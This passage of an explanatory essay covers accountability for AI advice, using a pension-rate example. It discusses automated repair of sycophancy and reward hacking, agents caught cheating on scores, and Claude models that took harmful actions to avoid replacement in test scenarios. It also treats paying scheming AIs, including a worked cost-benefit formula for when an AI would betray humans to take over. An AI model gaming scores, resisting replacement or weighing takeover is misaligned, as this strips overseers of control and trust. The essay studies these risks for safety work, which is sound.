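With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but usually bought the wrong thing. With simulated outcomes, they liked the chatbot less but found it more useful. Most of the benefit remained when the chatbot's own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

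The researchers then tested a different chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Half used a version trained with immediate feedback, and half used a version trained with simulated outcomes. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. After they learned whether their purchases met their requirements, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first version and 23 per cent for the second.

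This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least for simple purchases. The participants shopped to requirements the researchers gave them and received replies written in advance. The effect on other tasks was smaller. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. Training with immediate feedback raised the score to 0.700, and training with simulated outcomes lowered it to 0.667.

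Liang and colleagues argue that the method can help even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes and so gains nothing by misleading people. But the chatbot can still learn to give bad advice from those mistakes. If a simulator assumed that people who postpone their pensions have average health, 7 per cent would look affordable in every simulated future, and training would reinforce the error. The shopping task avoided this problem because a table listed which televisions had 8K.

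The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that simulated feedback approaches the ideal as the simulation covers more time. Their result implies that if each year counts 5 per cent less than the one before, a five-year simulation could miss up to 77 per cent (0.95⁵) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice, and a twenty-year simulation up to 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). These are worst cases, but a pension rule affects payments for decades. The researchers acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage processes would need more flexible simulations.

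A developer that used the real results of a model's advice would not need a simulator. But those results would arrive years later, after the version that gave the advice had been retired, so the developer would need to have kept the advice to train a successor on it.

### Automated repair of known faults

Once developers have a test for a fault, they may soon be able to correct it with little human work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduced sycophancy and other known faults in language models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined ten faults in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a larger study that Anthropic published in August 2026.

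For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes applying it to a small model, and receive a score on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method had closed. Raising a result from 0.60 to 0.70, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's result on every one.

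Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, a range it describes as running "from sycophancy to reward hacking". The wording suggests sycophancy improved least, and two of the study's separate runs on sycophancy closed only 23 and 29 per cent. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

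The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven faults for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the best methods reported in the study came from those 39 attempts.

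The repairs may have had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, although each drop was within the margin of error. The researchers also didn't check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

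In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on a test covering all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. In principle, a developer could therefore use an existing model to correct a stronger successor.

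This would speed up the fourth step, but only after someone had noticed the bad pension rate and worked out why it was wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve against. They also found that methods developed on only one benchmark didn't generalise. If a developer turned the pension case into a single test question, the successor model might set pension rates well but make the same mistake with health insurance, where people who expect to be ill are more likely to buy cover.

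### What a correction does for people already harmed

A better successor helps its future users, but not someone who resigned from a job in April 2025 because ChatGPT had praised a hopeless business plan. Reversing the update did not settle the lawsuits over GPT-4o either.

In its two posts, OpenAI explained fairly candidly how it had released a bad update, but not why ChatGPT gave a particular person a particular answer. OpenAI also decided what to disclose. Readers such as Willison could complain that the first post lacked detail, but they couldn't make OpenAI write a second. In Bovens's terms, the episode involved a good deal of learning and openness but not much accountability.

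Kun puts better future conduct first, and on that view training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic would be the most important thing OpenAI could do. But Kun's opening example, Magna Carta, also includes a remedy for past wrongs. The English charter of 1215 let four barons bring an offence to the king and "claim immediate redress", and a promise that his successor would behave better would hardly have satisfied them.

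A developer that discovers a fault could at least warn the people who received the affected advice. It knows when the faulty version was in service and may still have customers' contact details, even if it has deleted their conversations. Suppose the developer finds out after two years that its retired model ignored who was likely to postpone a pension. If it only corrects the successor, the legislature will go on offering new applicants 7 per cent. If it also tells the committee, the legislature can lower that rate three years before the fund's own results would have revealed the problem.

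## Keeping retired models for later examination and reward

To find a fault in a retired model, a developer needs either old test results or the model itself. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models its own staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic also interviews models when it deprecates them. Staff ask about the model's development and use, record the answers and keep them with a report on its deployment. They take particular care to ask about its preferences for future models, though the company doesn't promise to act on the answers. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were generally neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models.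 Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of claude.ai could still choose the model after its retirement, and developers could apply to use it through the API. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff planned to review its weekly essays and post them unedited. Anthropic started with Opus 3 partly because so many users and researchers liked its character, and did not commit to doing the same for every model.

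### What the promise offers people who relied on advice

Anthropic wanted to reduce four downsides of retiring models. In invented test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. Some users prefer an old model even when its successor is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also thinks that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which it calls the most speculative of the four concerns.

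Only the research reason is closely related to checking old advice, and it gives outsiders no right to do so. If the pension committee asked Anthropic to restart the version that recommended 7 per cent, the company could refuse without breaking its promise.

The retirement interview wouldn't help the committee much either. It would probably take place years before the fund's results arrived, so the interviewers wouldn't know to ask about the pension rate. The model probably couldn't tell them anyway, because its weights don't normally record its conversations with customers. Anthropic had to tell Opus 3 how people had used it and responded to it. The company also acknowledges that an interview's setting and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

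If a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta and OpenAI have done for some models, others can keep the model even if the developer hasn't promised to preserve it. OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT as a concession to users, but this did not commit the company to preserving old models.

### What reviewers could learn from a stored model

The transcript shows what the model told the committee, and any saved documents can show the basis for its answer, such as an outdated life table that the staff supplied. If the developer agrees to restart that version, examiners can also test how it would have answered a different question.

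Such a test could help settle who was at fault. The reviewers would ask the model the staff's original question many times, then do the same with an added sentence saying that healthy people are more likely to postpone their pensions. If the recommendation falls from 7 per cent to 5, the staff's omission mattered, although the committee could still argue that a good adviser would have raised the point unprompted. If the model recommends 7 per cent either way, the staff have a much better defence.

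Ku and Siddiqui propose that the reviewers settle the questions and the rules for comparing answers before seeing any results. They also calculate how many runs a firm conclusion requires. If a model gives the same answer 30 times in a row, a 95 per cent confidence interval still allows for a different answer up to about 11 per cent of the time. Bringing that figure below 2.4 per cent takes 157 identical answers. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, which may be wrong if the service stores and reuses earlier work.

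A model's written reasons are less stable than its decisions. When Siddiqui ran each case three times on two Llama models, the reasons changed in 40 of the 100 combinations of model and case, but in 38 of those 40 the decision stayed the same. The count includes small changes of wording, so the substance of the reasons may often have stayed the same too. Still, reviewers shouldn't treat one saved explanation as a reliable account of how the model arrived at 7 per cent.

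To repeat the committee's request properly, reviewers need much more than the weights:

| What has to survive | Who probably has it | How it could have affected the 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | The model may have learned a poor rule for setting pension rates |
| Full conversation | Legislature | An earlier message may have mentioned that the chair favoured 7 |
| Retrieved documents | Legislature, or nobody if the model searched the web | The fund's accounts may have contained an error that it has since corrected |
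| Standing instructions, settings and safety filters | Developer and the contractor that built the chat tool | An instruction to keep answers short may have discouraged conditions |
| Tools | Contractor | A calculator or life-table search may have returned a wrong number |
| Serving software | Developer | The same weights can give different answers on a different system |

Anthropic's commitments mention the weights, interviews and reports but not the other items. Ku and Siddiqui propose that organisations assemble a package of evidence when they make an important decision. It would contain the inputs, the settings and any identifier the provider supplies for its serving system, with hashes that would reveal later alterations. It would also list the questions that nobody had tested, so that later readers wouldn't assume from a complete file that everything had been investigated.

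### Why a successor is a poor substitute

If nobody kept the old version, reviewers may be tempted to question its replacement instead. Siddiqui's test of 50 approve-or-decline cases shows why this is risky. The recommended replacement for Llama 3.3 70B reversed the older model's decision in 19 cases, or 38 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 25.9 to 51.8). The older model approved 23 cases and the replacement approved 6.

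Groq also recommended replacing the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-OSS 20B. That change reversed 32 of the 50 decisions, but the old model had approved 49 of the cases, so any stricter model would have reversed many of them.

Both figures come from a preprint and rest on an after-the-fact comparison with mismatched settings, which makes them less reliable. Siddiqui originally compared models within the Llama and GPT-OSS families and wrongly described each pair as a predecessor and its successor, although OpenAI released both GPT-OSS models on the same day.

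The developers have published the weights of all four models, so another researcher could repeat the comparison with the same settings. Nobody could do that with a private model whose developer had deleted it.

### Putting models in escrow

A developer that keeps the only copy of an old model controls evidence that might be used against the developer. Siddiqui's *The Retiring Witness*, which contains the census of retired models, argues for "evidentiary model escrow". In escrow, a company deposits something valuable with an independent party, which may release it only under agreed conditions. Some software buyers already use escrow to obtain a program's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt.

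For a retired model, the conditions could include a court order or the developer's closure. The independent party could run the reviewers' questions on the model and return the answers without handing over the weights. A hash recorded on the day of the advice would help confirm that the party was running the version that gave it.

Independence matters because a developer might prefer not to find the fault. Ku and Siddiqui treat a check by someone under the developer's administrative control as a different kind of evidence from an independent check, however careful that person is. They would also require a signature or similar proof that the independent checker had examined the material.

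Escrow could also protect the evidence if the developer fails. Anthropic's promise ends with the company, and a bankrupt developer's administrators might sell the weights or stop paying to store them. Having an outside examiner supervise tests on the developer's own machines would be cheaper than escrow and leave fewer copies to steal, but that arrangement would probably end with the developer too.

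### The costs and dangers of storage

Storing a model's weights is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is expensive, and Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. But reviewers might need a model for only a few days. A developer could load each old version once a year and answer all the accumulated requests, provided it kept the serving software working on newer hardware.

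Keeping conversations raises a privacy problem. A patient who asked about a diagnosis may want the record deleted, even though a reviewer would want it for investigating bad medical advice. The deployer could store the conversation under its own rules and leave the developer with only the weights and a hash. That might suit a legislature, which already keeps files on its bills, but a hospital would still have to decide how long to hold sensitive records on patients who came to no harm.

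Security is a stronger reason to delete some models. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines that a developer discovers after release that its model can help people build biological weapons. He argues that keeping the weights might then be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out of the company. He thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have committed to preserving its models' weights.

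One reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping such a model offline for safety research and setting a date for its permanent deletion. Before deleting it, the developer could also ask it many questions about pensions, medicine and investments and save the answers. After that, reviewers would have some evidence of how the model behaved, but they couldn't ask it new questions.

### Paying a model once reviewers have checked its work

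A developer that keeps a model's weights could also reward the model years after retirement. Lukas Finnveden suggested this in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). Once researchers can identify old models' goals, people would reconstruct the models and give them resources for any long-term goals that could still be met, up to a fair maximum. Finnveden argues that it is morally good to compensate those who work for you. He also argues that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, has an alternative to seizing power if it can expect a reward for good work.

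Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, develops the practical argument by considering AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such an AI can expect to be replaced by a more capable successor, possibly with different goals, so it might do better to accept payment for admitting its misalignment or helping with safety work. Early replacement weakens the pension model's motive for care, but it could make such an AI more willing to accept a deal if the payment can still reach it after it retires.

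An AI can't own money or enforce a contract, so Stastny and his co-authors suggest a foundation whose trustees would represent its interests. Most of the payment would stay in escrow until better tools let investigators establish whether the AI had sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas. The foundation would also have to make sure somebody stored the AI's weights and important conversations.

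These proposals are meant to prevent AI takeover, but a developer could try something similar with ordinary advice. It might tell a model in 2026 that reviewers will examine some of its answers in 2031 and reward careful work. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an unsigned draft essay, explains that a delayed payment can reward conduct that nobody could judge until later, whereas training can reward only what developers can detect at the time.

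A retired model could then still be rewarded for how its advice turned out. In the earlier calculation, the value of care fell from 3.1 times its cost to 0.25 times because the model was unlikely to still be in service after five years. If the developer kept the weights and promised a reward as large as the sanction, the value would return to 3.1 times the cost, as long as the model was certain of receiving it.

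A model would have good reason to be less than certain of the reward. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden considers an offer that people have a 50 per cent chance of honouring, and supposes that the AI halves its value again because it can't fully trust the evidence. With those discounts, care is worth about 0.8 times its cost, and the developer would have to raise the reward from 100 to about 130 times that cost to make care worthwhile. Finnveden was discussing an offer of half of all future resources, and a promise of a small payment for pension advice should be easier to believe.

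He wants some payments to depend on whether an AI "genuinely did their best", which later technology might reveal. For advice, this would be fairer than paying by results. A model that worked carefully would earn its reward even if an unexpected medical breakthrough lengthened retirees' lives and drained the pension fund. It would also have less reason to recommend keeping the existing rules just to avoid a visible failure.

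Deciding how much to pay is harder. If the reward depends on the value a model added, the reviewers have to estimate what the legislature would have done without it. Finnveden also considers paying an AI enough that it wouldn't regret having helped. But an AI willing to destroy humanity would then receive more than one with moral objections to harming people, because the first gave up more by cooperating. An AI might also change its own goals to increase the payment.

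Finnveden opposes threatening AIs with punishment, so his version of later judgment would only offer rewards. Haggstrom rejects the related argument that developers should preserve weights to stop models from resisting shutdown. He argues that a developer that has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its model should never have built and released that model.

### What the model would have to want

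The delayed reward is most useful for a model with long-term goals that differ from its developer's. A payment due in 2031 would not motivate a model whose only goal was to get high scores during training. A model whose goal was for pensioners to be well off wouldn't need the payment, and Finnveden expects it would return the money or spend it in ways its developer approved of.

The unsigned essay sets out the choice facing such an AI. It should cooperate if:

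**value of payment × chance that humans stay in control > (value of AI takeover − value of payment) × chance that its betrayal causes humans to lose**

Suppose the AI values a takeover at 1 and the payment at 0.2. Humans have a 70 per cent chance of staying in control even if the AI betrays them, and a 5 per cent chance of losing control because of the betrayal. By betraying them, the AI would give up an expected 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2) in payment and gain an expected 0.04 (0.05 × (1 − 0.2)), so it should cooperate. If it expects only a 25 per cent chance of being paid, the payment is worth 0.05 to it. The expected loss then falls to 0.035 and the expected gain rises to 0.0475, so it should betray them.

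The result also depends on how much the AI wants. A modest payment could satisfy an AI with limited goals, but one that valued each additional unit of resources equally would need a far larger offer. Finnveden multiplied a series of guesses to estimate that a very ambitious scheme, in which a company promised 10 per cent of its shares to AIs, would reduce the risk of AI takeover by about 0.14 percentage points. He warns against taking the number at face value, and the estimate does not cover whether payment improves advice.

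Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes an experiment that tested a real payment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. However, the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish. The model may have responded to being heard, or to how the prompts described the situation. The experiment also didn't test a payment due years later.

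Even an effective payment could encourage the wrong behaviour. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed. A model might then scheme and keep the evidence to sell. If the developer of the pension model paid it for admitting mistakes, the model could likewise profit from making them. Paying only for mistakes made before the offer would avoid this the first time, but later models might expect another offer.

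### Which model would receive the payment

A popular model has many conversations at once, and the pension committee took part in only one of them. If the reward goes to the model version as a whole, one careless answer about pensions would barely affect a reward based on millions of answers. But all copies of the version share the same weights, so a tendency to neglect awkward facts would probably appear in many conversations, and a sample of them could reveal it.

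If the reward is meant for the particular conversation, someone would have to recreate that conversation first, because it ended when the staff closed the chat window. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in a passage quoted by Forethought, recommend storing the full state of an AI system at the end of each run, or enough information to reproduce it exactly. They suggest it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this storage, which would be $10,000 for a system that cost $10 million to run.

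Recreating the conversation would make the privacy problem worse, because it could require everything the user had typed. The model also might not regard the recreated conversation as itself. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* leaves open whether the relevant individual is the weights, one conversation or a larger system of many copies. If a model cared only about its current conversation, preserving its weights would give it no reason to plan for 2031.

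### Why the model might not believe the offer

Developers routinely test models in invented situations, including ones where a model seems to have a chance to do something forbidden, so an offer of payment could easily be another test. A user might also be impersonating the developer, and no law protects an AI from fraud. The developer can rerun a conversation with different promises until the model reveals what the developer wants to know, and the model would normally remember none of the earlier attempts.

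Finnveden hopes that more capable models will be better at recognising real evidence, such as emails and recordings of people arranging a payment. The models' training data may also include years of public discussion about whether a company keeps its promises. But expensive long-term arrangements could be easier to fake than to carry out, and a model might recognise this.

Forethought's draft policy is meant to make some of a developer's statements more believable. The developer would put a special pair of markers around those statements and promise not to lie between the markers, apart from stated exceptions. It would block users from typing the markers, log every use and publish a quarterly report. It would also save the weights of deployed models, and the prompts from experiments that deceived models, so that it could compensate the models later. The policy states an intention to compensate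 for harm but makes no firm commitment, because the details are unsettled.

The exceptions weaken the promise. False statements could still appear between the markers in a model's early training text, so that the model could read public discussion of the policy. A developer could also put false statements there when testing whether certain models could withstand any input, though it would first have to train those models not to rely on the markers. Stricter honesty would make offers more believable but would limit the experiments used to study how models behave. Forethought describes the draft as a starting point written in a few days.

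Even a sincere promise can fail. One reader of Finnveden's notes pointed out that an AI company can't guarantee it will have the power to keep its promise. Its future managers might also decide that paying a retired model is a waste of money, and the model couldn't complain unless somebody restarted it.

Promises of small payments due soon would be easier to trust. For example, if the pension model's first-year forecast proved accurate, the developer could make a promised donation and publish the receipt. Later versions' training data could then include evidence that the company keeps small promises for a year, but a model deciding how carefully to set a pension rate still could not be sure of being paid in five years.
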